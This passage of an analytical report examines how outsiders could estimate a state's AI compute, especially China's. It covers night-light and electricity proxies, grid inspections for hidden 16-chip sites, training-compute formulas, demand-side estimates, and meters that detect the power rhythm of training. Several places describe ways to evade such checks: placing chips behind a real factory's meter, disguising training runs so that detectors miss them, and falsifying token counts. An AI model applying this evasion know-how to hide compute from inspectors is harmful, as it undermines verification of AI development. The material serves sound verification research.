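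Martinez found that autocracies overstate their yearly growth by about 35%. The Becker Friedman Institute's summary gives the example of a government reporting true growth of 2% as 2.7%. An earlier draft, *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Estimates?* (2018), used data only up to 2008 and put the exaggeration in the most autocratic countries at 15–30%, so the percentage depends on the sample and the method.

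Martinez tested other explanations for the result, including that growth in autocracies might really produce less light, for example because they rely more on mining or their cities grow differently. The economy's mix of industries, urbanisation, access to electricity and the competence of statistical offices did not explain the result.

The timing of the exaggeration is stronger evidence. According to the draft, it was larger in years when lights suggested weak growth and in the year before an election. Among poor countries, it appeared only after their income had passed the limit for cheap loans and grants from the World Bank's fund for poor countries, when governments no longer gained by looking poor. Martinez also found it in investment and government spending, where statisticians rely on government data, but not in private consumption or foreign trade, which household surveys and trading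 partners can partly check. It is hard to think of a change in street lighting that would produce this pattern.

Martinez's 35% is relative to democracies, which may exaggerate too. *Political entrenchment and GDP misreporting* (2019) compared democracies' official growth with night lights and found that an overstatement of about 1% was associated with a later rise of about 0.5% in support for the party in power. If democracies do exaggerate, autocracies exaggerate by more than 35%.

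It is also an average, and the true figure for any one autocracy could be far from it. *Governments manipulate official Statistics* (2024) found that the gap between official GDP and GDP predicted from lights was smaller in democracies and open economies, but larger in decentralised states. China's fairly open economy would therefore predict a smaller gap, while its autocratic government and powerful provinces would predict a larger one. Martinez's draft cites evidence that provincial officials exaggerate the growth they report to Beijing. Some of them probably exaggerate computing power too, since local governments also compete on that.

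### The dispute over Chinese growth and energy use

Applying the draft's average correction to China reduces its growth between 1992 and 2008 from more than 3.3-fold to a little under 2.5-fold. Economists who have studied China on its own disagree about whether its official figures need any correction.

The economist Thomas Rawski started the best-known dispute in 2001. Chinese statistics showed that GDP had grown by almost 25% between 1997 and 2000, while energy consumption had fallen by almost 13%. Rawski pointed out that energy use in Japan, Taiwan and South Korea had risen during their periods of fast growth. He thought China's true growth in 1998 was between −2% and 2%, while the government had reported 7.8%.

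Other economists replied that China was using energy much more efficiently. The government was closing wasteful state factories, surviving firms were replacing old boilers, and light industry and services were growing faster than steel and cement. Changes like these can let a country produce more with less coal, at least for a few years.

The energy figures also turned out to be wrong. Beijing had ordered the closure of tens of thousands of small coal mines, but many kept operating without reporting their output. Chinese statisticians later revised coal use upwards, which removed most of the fall in energy consumption. Electricity use, which is harder to hide than coal from a village mine, had risen by nearly a fifth over the same three years. Rawski may still have been right that growth was slower than the government said, but the fall in energy use was poor evidence for it.

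Li Keqiang, who later became premier, reportedly told the American ambassador in 2007 that Chinese GDP figures were "man-made" and that he watched electricity use, rail freight and bank lending instead. Analysts turned these into an index, and when it fell sharply in 2015, some concluded that the economy was close to recession. Hunter Clark, Maxim Pinkovskiy and Xavier Sala-i-Martin disputed this in 2017. They used night lights to work out how much weight to give each indicator, and their estimates suggested that growth had been, if anything, higher than the official rate. Rail freight depends heavily on coal and steel, so an index that includes it can fall sharply while services keep growing.

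Clark's team and Martinez both used night lights but reached opposite conclusions about China, which suggests that lights alone cannot settle the question. Martinez applied a pattern from many countries to China, while Clark's team used lights to choose among China's own statistics. The second approach is better suited to a single country, but it cannot correct a bias that all the Chinese indicators share.

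A proxy works only if its relation to the target stays stable or changes in ways the analyst can measure. Energy per unit of Chinese output was falling in the late 1990s, so estimates of output that assumed a constant ratio were wrong. The ratio of electricity to AI compute is even less stable, since the power needed per H100e varies more than fivefold across chips. At a site like Google's in Omaha, where new chips should raise compute much faster than power, an analyst who assumed a fixed ratio would miss most of the growth.

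### Two million H100s in China's electricity total

China's declared stock in mid-2026 was about 2.2 million H100e. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, a study of the American grid, estimates that 16 H100s draw about 26 kW with their servers and cooling, or 1.6 kW each. Two million of them running all year would use

2,000,000 × 1.6 kW = 3.2 GW

3.2 GW × 8,760 hours ≈ 28 TWh

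China consumes roughly 10,000 TWh of electricity a year, so the chips' share is just under 0.3%. A stock made up entirely of Nvidia's Blackwell chips would need about half as much power. An all-Huawei stock could need nearly twice as much, at the rate Epoch AI found for Horinger, which would bring the share to about half a percent at most.

Such a small share is undetectable in the national total. Chinese electricity use has been growing by 5–7% a year, or 500 to 700 TWh, which is about 20 times the chips' entire consumption. To tell a stock of 2 million H100e from one of 3 million, an analyst would have to predict the rest of the economy's power use to within about 0.1%.

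Even a perfect forecast would not be enough, because grid operators don't know exactly how much electricity their wires lose as heat. Parshall cites a British estimate that this uncertainty is 0.15–0.3% of the electricity distributed. On a grid the size of China's, that would be 15 to 30 TWh, as much as all the AI chips use.

Night lights don't help estimate a state's AI compute. A data centre turns its power into heat rather than light, so at night it looks no brighter from above than a warehouse with the same outdoor lighting.

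### What regional and sectoral figures add

A data center is easier to detect in a city's electricity total than in a province's. Suppose a province uses 500 TWh a year and a city within it uses 10 TWh. If the open part of Huawei's Horinger campus drew 170 MW all year, it would use about 1.5 TWh, or 0.3% of the province's electricity and 15% of the city's. A 15% jump in the city's use in one year would be hard to explain any other way, unless a smelter had also opened.

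Some regional grids already carry a heavy load from data centres. In *Concentrated siting of AI data centers drives regional power-system stress*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) projected the power demand of six large American technology companies in 2030 and divided it by each region's generating capacity. The ratio was nearly 0.5 for Ireland, but below 0.1 for Texas and Japan. These forecasts rely partly on language models' analysis of company reports and news, so they are better for ranking regions than for measuring the load in any of them. They suggest that a hidden campus of a given size would be much easier to notice in Irish electricity statistics than in Texan ones.

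Electricity figures by sector can help in a similar way. Chen and colleagues cite an International Energy Agency estimate that data centres used 415 TWh worldwide in 2024. China accounted for about a quarter of that, or roughly 100 TWh, so two million H100e would use more than a quarter of what all Chinese data centres used that year. But the number of ordinary servers is also growing, and China's published category for information services includes telephone networks. An analyst would have to subtract the electricity used by both before attributing any growth to AI.

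Analysts who know where the data centres are can learn more from detailed local records. *Certificates without Electrons?* (Golden, Balasubramanian and Balasubramanian, 2026) compared American areas near AI data centres with similar areas elsewhere, before and after companies released large models. Near the data centres, fossil-fuel power stations generated hundreds of gigawatt-hours more, and wholesale prices rose by up to 25% in the most affected zone of PJM, a grid that covers much of the eastern United States.

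This is some evidence that AI leaves a trace in public grid data, but the method starts from known locations and release dates. The researchers could confirm the training location and date for only four models and had to use release dates for most of the others. Finding an unknown data centre from a rise in prices would be much harder, because weather, fuel costs and new factories also move prices. The effect on power quality reversed in places with on-site generation, so a site with its own power station may not show the same signs.

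An analyst who knows exactly how much power a site uses still has to convert kilowatts into chips. Newkirk, Fernandez and colleagues (2025) found in *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models* that servers with eight H100s averaged no more than 76% of their rated 10.2 kW, even during demanding training jobs. A site whose servers draw 10 MW in total would have about 7,800 H100s if they ran at rated power, but about 10,300 if they ran at 76% of it. In the paper's tests, estimates based on rated power were wrong by 27–37%, while those from a model fitted to power measurements were wrong by about 11%.

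### Finding 16 chips on the American grid

Parshall asked what the smallest site is that the owner of the electricity records could find. The study starts with 16 H100s because a treaty proposed by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, would leave clusters up to that size unregistered. Sixteen chips are far too few to matter alone, but a developer could link many such sites over the internet and train one model across them.

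An eight-chip server is rated at 10.2 kW, or about 1.28 kW per chip, and jobs run at about 80% of that. Sixteen chips therefore need about 16 kW, and Parshall adds 60% for cooling, which brings the total to about 26 kW. An average American household uses 1.2 kW, so the site would draw as much power as 20 homes, which practically rules out a house as the location.

A site with its own commercial meter would also stand out. Only about 943,000 of the 5.9 million commercial buildings in the United States average more than 25 kW, and most of those use far more power by day than at night. The load factor, which is average demand divided by peak demand, is about 0.5 for a typical business and close to 1 for chips that train around the clock. In a sample of 796 buildings that averaged at least 50 kW, only six had a load factor above 0.9 in a typical month.

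If the same 0.8% applied to all 943,000 buildings, inspectors would have about 7,500 to visit. The real number could be quite different, because the sample is mostly universities and public buildings, and supermarket freezers or factory night shifts would also raise the load factor.

Power companies can also look for the site further up the network, on the feeders, which are the lines that leave local substations. A feeder carries about 6 MW on three wires, so 26 kW is about 1% of one wire's peak load. On a small network that Parshall studied, the jump when the chips switched on at night was seven to eight times the normal fluctuation, but during the day ordinary equipment caused larger jumps. Parshall calculates that even one false alarm a day per feeder would produce about 6 million a month across the country's 200,000 feeders, so the search would need far better detectors or a way to narrow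 down the area first.

### How many inspections it would take

A site behind a larger customer's meter is much harder to find, because the power company sees only the total. Parshall assumes that a hidden site can use at most a fifth of the host's electricity without attracting attention. Under that assumption, about 235,000 American sites are large enough to hide 16 chips. Fewer than a thousand could hide 2,048 chips, which draw 3.3 MW, and only around fifty industrial sites could hide 20,000.

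No meter reading will pick out the right host, so inspectors would have to visit hosts at random. The number of visits they need is

visits = N × [1 − (1 − g)^(1/S)] ÷ d

N is the number of possible hosts, S is the number of hidden sites, g is the desired chance of finding at least one of them, and d is the chance that a visit to the right place succeeds. For a training run spread over 131 sites of 16 chips, with a 95% chance of detection and no failed visits,

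235,000 × [1 − 0.05^(1/131)] ≈ 5,300 visits

That is about 2,650 a year over two years. The table gives Parshall's results for runs of different sizes. For comparison, GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, probably took about 2 × 10^25 operations to train.

| Operations in the training run | Sites of 16 chips | Visits a year | Sites of 128 chips | Visits a year | Sites of 2,048 chips | Visits a year |
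| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10^25 | 13 | 24,112 | 2 | 8,239 | 1 | 329 |
| 10^26 | 131 | 2,649 | 18 | 1,627 | 1 | 329 |
| 10^27 | 1,313 | 267 | 174 | 181 | 12 | 77 |

Small runs are the hardest to catch because they need so few sites. America's workplace-safety agency carries out about 30,000 inspections a year, so most of the numbers in the table look manageable for a large country. However, they apply only if inspectors know the size of the sites they are looking for. If they don't, they need about 40,000 visits a year for the smallest run, 6,700 for the middle one and 800 for the largest. If half the visits to the right place fail, most of the numbers in the table double, and catching runs on only one or two sites takes even more visits.

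The limit of a fifth also matters, and it is an assumption rather than a measurement. If power companies overlooked larger increases, more buildings could hide a site and inspectors would have to visit more of them.

One discovery from these inspections is enough to expose a forbidden training run, but it shows little about how many chips are still hidden. Inspectors could roughly estimate the total from the share of random visits that find a hidden site. If 1,000 visits found two, the best estimate for all 235,000 hosts would be 470 sites, or about 7,500 chips if each site had 16. With only two discoveries, though, the 90% interval would run from about 80 sites to nearly 1,500.

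### Stolen power in British Columbia

Power companies have found thousands of hidden loads of roughly this size. By the early 2010s, cannabis growers in British Columbia were stealing about 850 GWh a year from BC Hydro, the public utility. Parshall estimates from police records that a typical grower's lamps drew 20 to 32 kW, which implies 3,000 to 4,800 sites. Counting fans and cooling would reduce the estimate to 1,200 to 1,700 sites.

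The stolen power was 1.6% of the utility's sales, a share about five times as large as that of AI chips in China. Nobody could have measured it from the provincial total alone, because it was only a seventh of the electricity that BC Hydro already recorded as lost or used by its own system. The company found most of the growers by looking at smaller parts of the network. It installed smart meters and analysed their readings, and from 2015 it also compared the two ends of each feeder:

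unbilled power = power entering the feeder − power on customers' meters − expected losses

BC Hydro looked for electricity theft by comparing the power each feeder delivered with the power recorded by its customers' meters, after allowing for losses in the wires. If a feeder delivered 4,000 kW, the meters recorded 3,850 kW and the wires should have lost 120 kW, about 30 kW was missing, and field investigators went to look for it. The utility built this system from about 9,100 measuring points, most of them devices already on its lines. It says its smart-meter programme cut theft by more than 80%, but the feeder comparisons can account for only part of that drop, since theft had been falling since 2012. Most of these details come from the study's appendices, which Parshall says are AI-generated, though they cite the utility's own reports.

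The precedent applies only partly to AI chips. Subtracting customers' metered use from the power supplied reveals power that nobody has paid for. An operator who pays the bill adds the same amount to both figures, so the difference stays at zero. BC Hydro also had a financial reason to search for the growers, but a power company has no such reason to search for a company that buys 26 kW at the commercial rate. A regulator would have to order it to do so.

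### When the state being checked owns the meters

Parshall's results apply to a government that is searching its own territory and trusts its own meters. A foreign estimator has no access to the meters or customer records. State-owned companies run China's main grids, and the government could refuse to share their data or alter it before sharing it. The study also excludes sites that generate their own electricity.

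When China banned cryptocurrency mining in 2021, its central planning agency ordered officials to analyse abnormal electricity use and inspect large data centres. The grid company in Sichuan identified 26 mining projects, which the province ordered closed. Officials in Jiangsu used network traffic instead, and found 4,502 internet addresses connected to mining. About a fifth of those addresses belonged to public bodies, universities and companies whose machines hackers had taken over.

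Many miners evaded the Chinese government's search. Parshall cites Cambridge University data that put China's share of the world's Bitcoin mining at 22.3% in September 2021, after almost none in August. The government had full access to the meters and strongly wanted to find the machines, but it still missed a large part of them. A foreign government with partial access should expect to do worse.

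An arms-control agreement could give inspectors some of the access they lack, for instance by letting them put their own meters on feeders and substations. Crude falsification would then be difficult. If a power company underreported one factory's use by 30 MW, the substation above it would show 30 MW that no customer had used, and the company would have to alter that reading too, and then the one above it. But a state that put chips behind a real factory's meter would not need to falsify any reading, because the factory's total would be correct.

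## Estimating training activity from models, usage and power draw

An accurate count of a country's chips, or of the electricity they use, does not show what the chips are doing. A hundred thousand H100s might be training one large model, running thousands of small experiments, answering users' questions or sitting idle because the wiring is unfinished. An outsider can estimate some of this activity from the models that developers release and how much people use them. An inspector with a meter on a data centre's power supply can also look for training while it happens.

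### Working back from a finished model

Developers train language models on text split into tokens, each a word or part of a word. A simple rule gives the number of operations:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

For each token, the model uses every parameter in one multiplication and one addition. Calculating how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations per parameter, for a total of about six. *NITP* (2026), a paper on a training method, credits this rule to Kaplan and colleagues (2020) and Hoffmann and colleagues (2022).

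The rule in this form applies to dense models, in which every token uses every parameter. Many recent large models are mixtures of experts, which send each token through only a few of their sub-networks. For these, *Hugging Carbon* (2026), a study of carbon emissions from training, replaces the total number of parameters with the number active for each token.

The Chinese developer DeepSeek published the necessary figures for its V4-Pro model in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). The model has 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active, and DeepSeek pre-trained it on 33 trillion tokens:

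6 × 49 × 10^9 × 33 × 10^12 ≈ 9.7 × 10^24 operations

Using all 1.6 trillion parameters would make the estimate 33 times too high. The rule also ignores the computation used to compare tokens with each other, which the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) puts at about 2% of the total for its own model. The share can be larger when a model trains on long sequences, and DeepSeek trained V4-Pro on sequences of up to a million tokens.

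To convert operations into chips, the estimator needs three more numbers:

chips = training compute ÷ (rated speed × utilisation × time)

Utilisation here is the share of the chips' rated speed that goes into the operations in the formula. It covers only chips assigned to the run, not idle chips elsewhere. It is usually low because chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for each other. The Beam developers measured 21% during steady training and 18% when they included slow periods after restarts. *EngGPT2* (2026) reports an average of 21% for another model, with peaks of 31%, and *Hugging Carbon* cites cases below 10%.

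DeepSeek probably used its chips more efficiently when training its older V3 model. V3 has 37 billion active parameters, and DeepSeek reported 14.8 trillion training tokens and 2.788 million GPU-hours on Nvidia H800s, which have the same rated speed as H100s. These figures imply that the chips averaged 33% of their rated 16-bit speed.

DeepSeek's description of V4-Pro's pre-training does not include the number of chips or the length of the run. The table assumes a 90-day run on H100s at 16-bit precision.

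| Utilisation | H100-hours | H100s needed for 90 days |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 27 million | 12,600 |
| 21% | 13 million | 6,000 |
| 33% | 8.2 million | 3,800 |

If DeepSeek did most of the arithmetic at 8 bits, the rated speed doubles and every figure halves at the same utilisation. Even without that adjustment, 6,000 H100s are only 0.3% of the 1.8 million H100e that Chinese organisations own, by ChinaTalk's figures. If Chinese developers completed fifty such runs in a year at 21% utilisation, they would use an average of 74,000 H100s, or about 4% of the stock. Finished models are therefore very weak evidence of how many chips a country has.

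### Experiments, failed runs and false figures

The formula counts each training token once, but developers often have to repeat work. DeepSeek describes "notable instability challenges" with V4. It at first handled these by returning to an earlier version of the model and continuing from there. After pre-training, it trained separate specialist models for mathematics, coding and other subjects, then trained a single model to imitate them. The estimate of 9.7 × 10^24 operations excludes both the repeated work and the training done after pre-training.

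Experiments probably matter more. According to a note in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), most of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to research and experiments, and only a minority to final training runs. If DeepSeek divided its compute the same way, developing V4-Pro took more than twice the hours in the table. Failed experiments may leave no published record.

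Developers can also publish false figures. Anyone can count the parameters of a model whose files are public, but the files do not show how many tokens the developer trained it on. A developer that reported half the true number of tokens would halve the estimate. For a closed model, outsiders cannot check the parameter count either. Moonshot, another Chinese developer, launched its Kimi K3 model without disclosing its number of active parameters or its training data, according to *Kimi K3 Reveals How a Giant Frontier AI Model Works*.

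A model's performance is a poor substitute for the missing numbers. Moonshot said better methods made K3's training about 2.5 times as efficient as its predecessor's, so an analyst who used the old relation between compute and performance would overestimate K3's compute by that factor. A developer can also save compute by training on a rival model's answers. People have often suspected DeepSeek of this, but The Decoder's *As agentic AI pushes rivals to raise prices and cap usage* found no confirmation in the V4 report.

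Publishing several figures makes it harder to lie about one of them. The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes training a small Chinese model on 2.8 trillion tokens with 128 Huawei Ascend 910Bs in about 28 days. If a 910B is half as fast as a 910C, those chips running at full rated speed could have trained a model with at most 7 billion active parameters, so a claim of 20 billion would have to be false. At 21% utilisation, the limit is about 1.5 billion.

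The same check raises a question about *LongCat-2.0*, a model from the Chinese delivery company Meituan. Training its roughly 48 billion active parameters on more than 35 trillion tokens requires about 10^25 operations. The Decoder's *Meituan's LongCat-2.0 shows China can train massive AI models without Nvidia* reports that Meituan used more than 50,000 Chinese-made chips. XYZ Labs' *Meituan Trained a 1.6T-Parameter AI Model Without Nvidia GPUs* says observers widely infer that these were Ascend 910C-class chips.

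At 21% utilisation, 50,000 910Cs would finish the job in about 15 days, or 730,000 accelerator-days. Meituan says pre-training took "millions of accelerator-days". At two million, utilisation would have been under 8%. That is possible if Meituan had trouble with the chips, used slower ones or included experiments in its count. Meituan may also have written "days" when it meant "hours", since the run would take about 17 million accelerator-hours at 21%.

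A chip count gives only the rate at which a cluster can train a model. China Telecom says in *TeleChat to Xing4* (2026) that it pre-trained a model with 17 billion active parameters on 8,192 Ascend 910Cs. At 21% utilisation, that cluster could process about 1.1 trillion tokens a day, so the size of the run depends on whether it lasted a week or three months.

### Adding up China's demand for compute

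A broader estimate also has to include the compute used to serve users, which the training formula omits. Nick Corvino's five-step demand-side estimate for ChinaTalk includes both training and serving.

| Step | Calculation | H100e |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Running continuously to serve users | Sum of workloads | 237,000 |
| Installed to serve users | 237,000 ÷ 55% | 431,000 |
| Installed for training | 298 million hours ÷ 2,336 hours | 128,000 |
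| Minimum installed | Sum of the two rows above | 558,000 |
| All chips | 558,000 ÷ 20% | 2.8 million |

The largest item in the first row is 50,000 H100e for businesses that connect their software to AI models. Corvino started from an OpenAI report that about 200 organisations each used more than a trillion tokens a year and roughly 9,000 used more than 10 billion. At 0.8 million tokens per H100e-hour, these customers need at least 41,000 H100e. Corvino then added guesses for other American companies and assumed that Chinese businesses needed 40% as much as American ones. Another 30,000 H100e are for recommending videos and products, and 45,000 for surveillance, military and industrial uses. Corvino is least confident about the 45,000 figure.

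The conversion from tokens to chips is very uncertain. Corvino assumes that 300 million casual users, at about 1,000 tokens a day each, need only 1,000 H100e. At the tokens-per-chip rate used for businesses, they would need almost 16,000. Casual users may get smaller and cheaper models, but Corvino does not explain the difference.

A reader's comment on ChinaTalk raised a bigger problem. China's State Council Information Office had reportedly said that the country processed 140 trillion tokens a day. At Corvino's business rate, that would require 7.3 million H100e running continuously, more than twice as many as ChinaTalk thinks China can use. For 237,000 H100e to handle that volume, each would have to process about 25 million tokens an hour, 31 times Corvino's rate.

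This may be more plausible than it seems, because running a finished model takes only about two operations per active parameter per token. For DeepSeek's smaller V4-Flash, with 13 billion active parameters, 25 million tokens an hour is about 18% of an H100's rated 16-bit speed. Chips also process the text that users send much faster than they generate replies, and official totals may include a lot of that input text. But an estimator who can choose rates that differ by a factor of 31 can make demand match almost any stock of chips.

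For training, Corvino multiplied DeepSeek V3's reported 2.788 million GPU-hours by 1.5, on the theory that Chinese developers understate their compute to look efficient and to avoid attention to their chips. The higher total would lower V3's implied utilisation from 33% to 22%. Both are ordinary values, so the published figures cannot show whether DeepSeek understated its hours.

Corvino then estimated how many runs five large developers, ten medium-sized ones and five state or military bodies carried out each year, and added video models, self-driving simulations and research. The total was about 298 million H100e-hours, equal to 71 runs the size of the adjusted V3. Corvino assumed that training clusters work for four months a year and are busy 80% of that time, which gives 2,336 hours per chip. The 80% is the share of time the chips are assigned work, so they can be busy while using only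 21% of their rated speed.

### The share of the fleet at work

The last step divides the estimate by 0.2, which multiplies it by five, because Corvino assumes that 20% of all the chips China has bought are working at any moment. The rest are in transit, awaiting installation, held in reserve or idle between jobs. Corvino bases the 20% figure, and a plausible range of 10–30%, on conversations and on figures other people have proposed.

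| Share of all chips at work | Estimated total, H100e | Effect of raising the share by one point |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 5.6 million | −507,000 |
| 15% | 3.7 million | −233,000 |
| 20% | 2.8 million | −133,000 |
| 30% | 1.9 million | −60,000 |

Corvino says each percentage point moves the total by roughly 186,000 H100e. This is the average over the range from 10% to 30%. The effect is smaller near 20% and much larger near 10%.

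The method also appears to allow for idle chips twice. The 558,000 H100e already include serving chips that are idle 45% of the time and training chips that are idle for eight months a year. The amount running is 237,000 for users plus an average of 34,000 for training, or 271,000, which is less than 10% of 2.8 million. If 20% of the fleet were running at any moment, the total would be about 1.4 million.

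Agreement with ChinaTalk's supply-side total is therefore weak evidence, because the demand estimate could have matched any figure from 1.9 to 5.6 million, depending on the share chosen. The supply total also includes about a million rented H100e, while Corvino's 20% refers to chips that China has bought. The calculation is more useful in reverse, as an estimate of how many chips are in use. If Chinese organisations have access to 2.8 million H100e and the workload figures are about right, only a tenth of those chips are running at any moment.

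It is hard to say whether so much of the fleet could be idle. ChinaTalk's *China’s Weird Chip Surplus, Explained* described "fake" clusters of 10,000 chips and spare capacity in 2024, after many companies stopped training new models. But it expected the surplus to end in mid-2025. In July 2026, Moonshot had to pause new subscriptions to Kimi because it was short of compute, according to GenAI Assembling's *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*. There could be idle chips and a shortage at the same time, since a developer short of fast, well-connected chips gains little from slow ones in a provincial data centre.

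The share is also unlikely to stay constant. Corvino calculated that if user demand grew fivefold in 2026, China would need 11 million H100e by the end of the year. China's industry ministry declared only 2.2 million in June. If demand grew that fast, companies would mostly put idle chips to work or turn users away long before the stock reached 11 million.

### Epoch AI's estimates for individual developers

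Epoch AI estimates the compute available to five American developers without counting their users or workloads. For OpenAI, it starts with the company's own figures for data-centre power, which were 0.6 GW at the end of 2024 and 1.9 GW a year later. It then converts the power into chips, assuming that OpenAI's new chips each year matched the mix Nvidia was selling and allowing between one and a half and six months for installation.

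OpenAI's spending on cloud computing provides a check on the estimate from power. Dividing that spending by the price of renting a chip gives 1.64 million H100e for the end of 2025, close to the power method's 1.74 million. For the end of 2024, the spending method gives 506,000 and the power method 384,000, so the close match a year later was partly luck.

Google does not publish a figure for its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, so Epoch AI works down from the whole company's chips:

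4.98 million H100e owned × 69% operating × 46% for DeepMind ≈ 1.58 million H100e

The 46% involves a lot of guesswork, and the 90% interval runs from about 1 million to 2.5 million. The 69% comes from assumed delays between buying and installing chips, and the equivalent for Meta is 74%. These percentages are much higher than Corvino's 20%, partly because Epoch AI counts a chip as used once it is available to the developer, even if it is sometimes idle, and does not estimate how heavily it is used.

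Dividing Corvino's minimum installed base by 70% instead of 20% would give China about 800,000 H100e, less than half of what Chinese organisations own according to ChinaTalk's figures. Either China installs its chips much more slowly than Google and Meta do, or Corvino missed a lot of demand.

Epoch AI's method needs disclosures that Chinese developers rarely make. Even for OpenAI, it estimates only the total compute available. Reported spending suggests that OpenAI divided its compute about equally between research and serving users in 2025, a split that could not have been inferred from the power figure alone.

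### The rhythm of training in a power supply

A site's power use can show whether its chips are training a model, if someone measures it often enough. During training, thousands of chips process a batch of data together and then exchange results before starting the next batch. They draw about 30% less power during the exchange, so the site's demand rises and falls roughly once a second. Serving users produces no steady rhythm, because requests begin and end at different times.

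*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tested whether a meter on the site's supply could detect this cycle. The program divides five minutes of readings into overlapping 16-second pieces and measures how strongly the power fluctuates at each frequency. It then searches for a strong rhythm that persists from one piece to the next, allowing for gradual changes in speed because one overheating chip can slow all the others. A simpler test that searched for a fixed frequency detected 98% of runs with a steady rhythm, but only 59% when the rhythm drifted slightly.

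The new program detected at least 96% of runs that the operator had not tried to hide. On simulated sites that mainly served users, its false-alarm rate was 1% per five-minute period. A day has 288 such periods, so an honest operator's site would still set off about three false alarms a day.

Kimpson and colleagues therefore also combined the results over a longer period. An alarm goes off only when the accumulated evidence passes a level that an honest site should have at most a 0.1% chance of ever reaching. It went off on three of 2,000 simulated days at honest sites. When operators were hiding their runs, the test caught 44% of the runs within an hour and at least 87% within a day. Watching for longer would have caught almost none of the rest. But in a small experiment, the most successful disguise required 93% more compute to train an equally good model. Nobody knows whether a large model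 would require proportionally as much extra compute, or whether an untested disguise would require less.

All the power readings were simulated. Published measurements support the simulation of training, but the researchers designed the simulation of serving users themselves and have not checked it against a real site. Some work other than training also draws power in a regular rhythm, such as processing a large batch of stored requests. On a real Nvidia A100, the chip's own power management produced fluctuations at 0.31 to 0.45 cycles per second, which overlap the range the program searches. An alarm would justify an inspection but would not prove that anyone had trained a model.

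The meter can be fairly simple. It must take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second. With one-second averages, the detection rate fell to 32%. Ordinary billing records, which have one reading every 15 minutes or every hour, are useless for this purpose, and so are the grid records that can reveal a large load.

Installing the meter would be harder. Inspectors would have to connect it to the site's power supply and prevent tampering, which a foreign government could do only with the host state's consent. They also could not use it to measure a data centre they had not found.

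Sensors closer to the chips can be more precise, but they need more intrusive access. Kimpson and colleagues cite a study in which a probe on a chip's power cables distinguished training from other work with 97% accuracy. In another, the chips' own activity counters identified training 98.2% of the time, but when the operator disguised the work, the rate fell to 43–87% in the hardest cases.

Inspectors can roughly estimate the size of a training run from how long its rhythm lasts, though the rhythm alone does not reveal it. Suppose they detect 60 days of training at a site known to have 8,000 H100s. At a utilisation of 21–33%, the chips could have performed between 8.6 × 10^24 and 1.4 × 10^25 operations, about as many as V4-Pro required. If the developer had declared a model that needed only 2 × 10^24, the inspectors could ask what the chips had been doing for the rest of the time, and the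 developer might truthfully answer that it had been running experiments.

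## Combining estimates when the state can distort the evidence

Every method described so far uses evidence that somebody could distort, and people have more reason to do so once they know an estimator relies on it. Anyone who combines methods has to judge how hard each kind of evidence is to falsify and whether all the estimates could be wrong for the same reason.

### How a watched indicator decays

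In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, observed that statistical relationships tend to break down once a government uses them for control. A year later the American psychologist Donald Campbell wrote that the more officials rely on a number, such as a test score or a crime rate, the more people will corrupt it. Campbell's effect often involves fraud, while Goodhart's can occur without dishonesty because people may just change what they do.

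European budget deficits are a well-documented case. From the 1990s, countries that wanted to use the euro had to keep the government's yearly deficit to 3% of GDP. Governments also had to report their debt, and the two figures are linked:

rise in debt = deficit + other changes

The other changes include legitimate items, such as exchange-rate movements and loans to public companies. Jürgen von Hagen and Guntram Wolff found in 2006 that governments subject to the limit had used this category to hide part of their deficits. The hidden amounts still showed up in the debt figures, because lenders keep their own records of what a government owes. But it can take years to discover a hidden deficit. In October 2009 Greece raised its estimate of that year's deficit from 3.7% of GDP to 12.5%, and the final figure was above 15%.

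Chinese electricity data may have been distorted in a similar way. Li Keqiang's reported remark that he trusted these data more than GDP figures became public in 2010. In June 2012 the New York Times reported that local officials had pressed power-plant managers not to tell Beijing how far demand had fallen. The claim came from unnamed executives, but it fits the fact that unused coal was piling up in storage yards.

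China has set a target for its official count of AI compute, 9,800 exaflops by 2030 (TechNode, *China targets 9,800 EFLOPS of intelligent computing capacity by 2030*, 2026). The latest total is 2,592 exaflops at the end of September 2026, or about 2.6 million H100e at 16 bits (周 and 赵, *我国智能算力规模达2592EFLOPS*, 2026). To reach the target, China has to add about 424 exaflops a quarter, slightly more than the 407 it added between June and September. The industry ministry is roughly on schedule, so it has little need to exaggerate yet, but a long memory shortage could put it behind and give it a reason to.

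The ministry also said that the September total was up 146% from a year earlier, which implies about 1,050 exaflops in September 2025. China therefore added around 270 exaflops in the third quarter of 2025, 540 in the fourth, and about 300 in each of the next two. Deliveries timed for the end of the year, or a wider count, are likelier explanations for the fourth-quarter jump than figures inflated to meet the five-year plan that was ending. The plan's target for AI compute was only about 105 exaflops at 32 bits, or very roughly 840 at 16 bits, and China had probably passed that by September 2025.

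Customs labels may be becoming less reliable too. Malaysia has required permits for exports of American AI chips since July 2025, so labelling a shipment accurately now draws scrutiny. The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* (2026) describes 72 server units that a sender had declared as "computer components". That was in June, four months before officers at the same airport found the 30 servers labelled as electric components. Two seizures cannot show a trend, because nobody knows how often smugglers used false labels before permits were required.

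An estimator can slow the decay by keeping the method secret. The US tax authority, for example, does not publish the formula that helps it choose which returns to audit. Research groups that publish their methods would lose outside checks on their work if they did the same.

### Which evidence is hardest to distort

The table ranks the main kinds of evidence from hardest to easiest to distort. The order is a judgement, and it would change for a different country.

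| Evidence | Who controls it | Cheapest way to distort it | What could expose the distortion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Foreign chipmakers' sales, Taiwan's exports | Companies and governments outside China | False accounts or customs returns | Records of suppliers and customers |
| Satellite images | Satellite companies, though the state controls the ground | Many small sites, or fans running at empty ones | Thermal images, chip supply |
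| Indictments and press investigations | Foreign prosecutors and reporters | Better concealment by smugglers | Later cases, serial numbers |
| Electricity records | State-owned grid companies | Chips behind a factory's meter | The factory's output |
| Both partners' customs records | Two customs offices and the traders | The same false label on both forms | Weights, unit values, Taiwan's exports |
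| Serial numbers | The chipmaker | Random numbering | Teardowns, component supply |
| Training figures | The developer | A false token count | Model files, chip-hours |
| National total | The ministry | A different number, or a different precision | All of the above |
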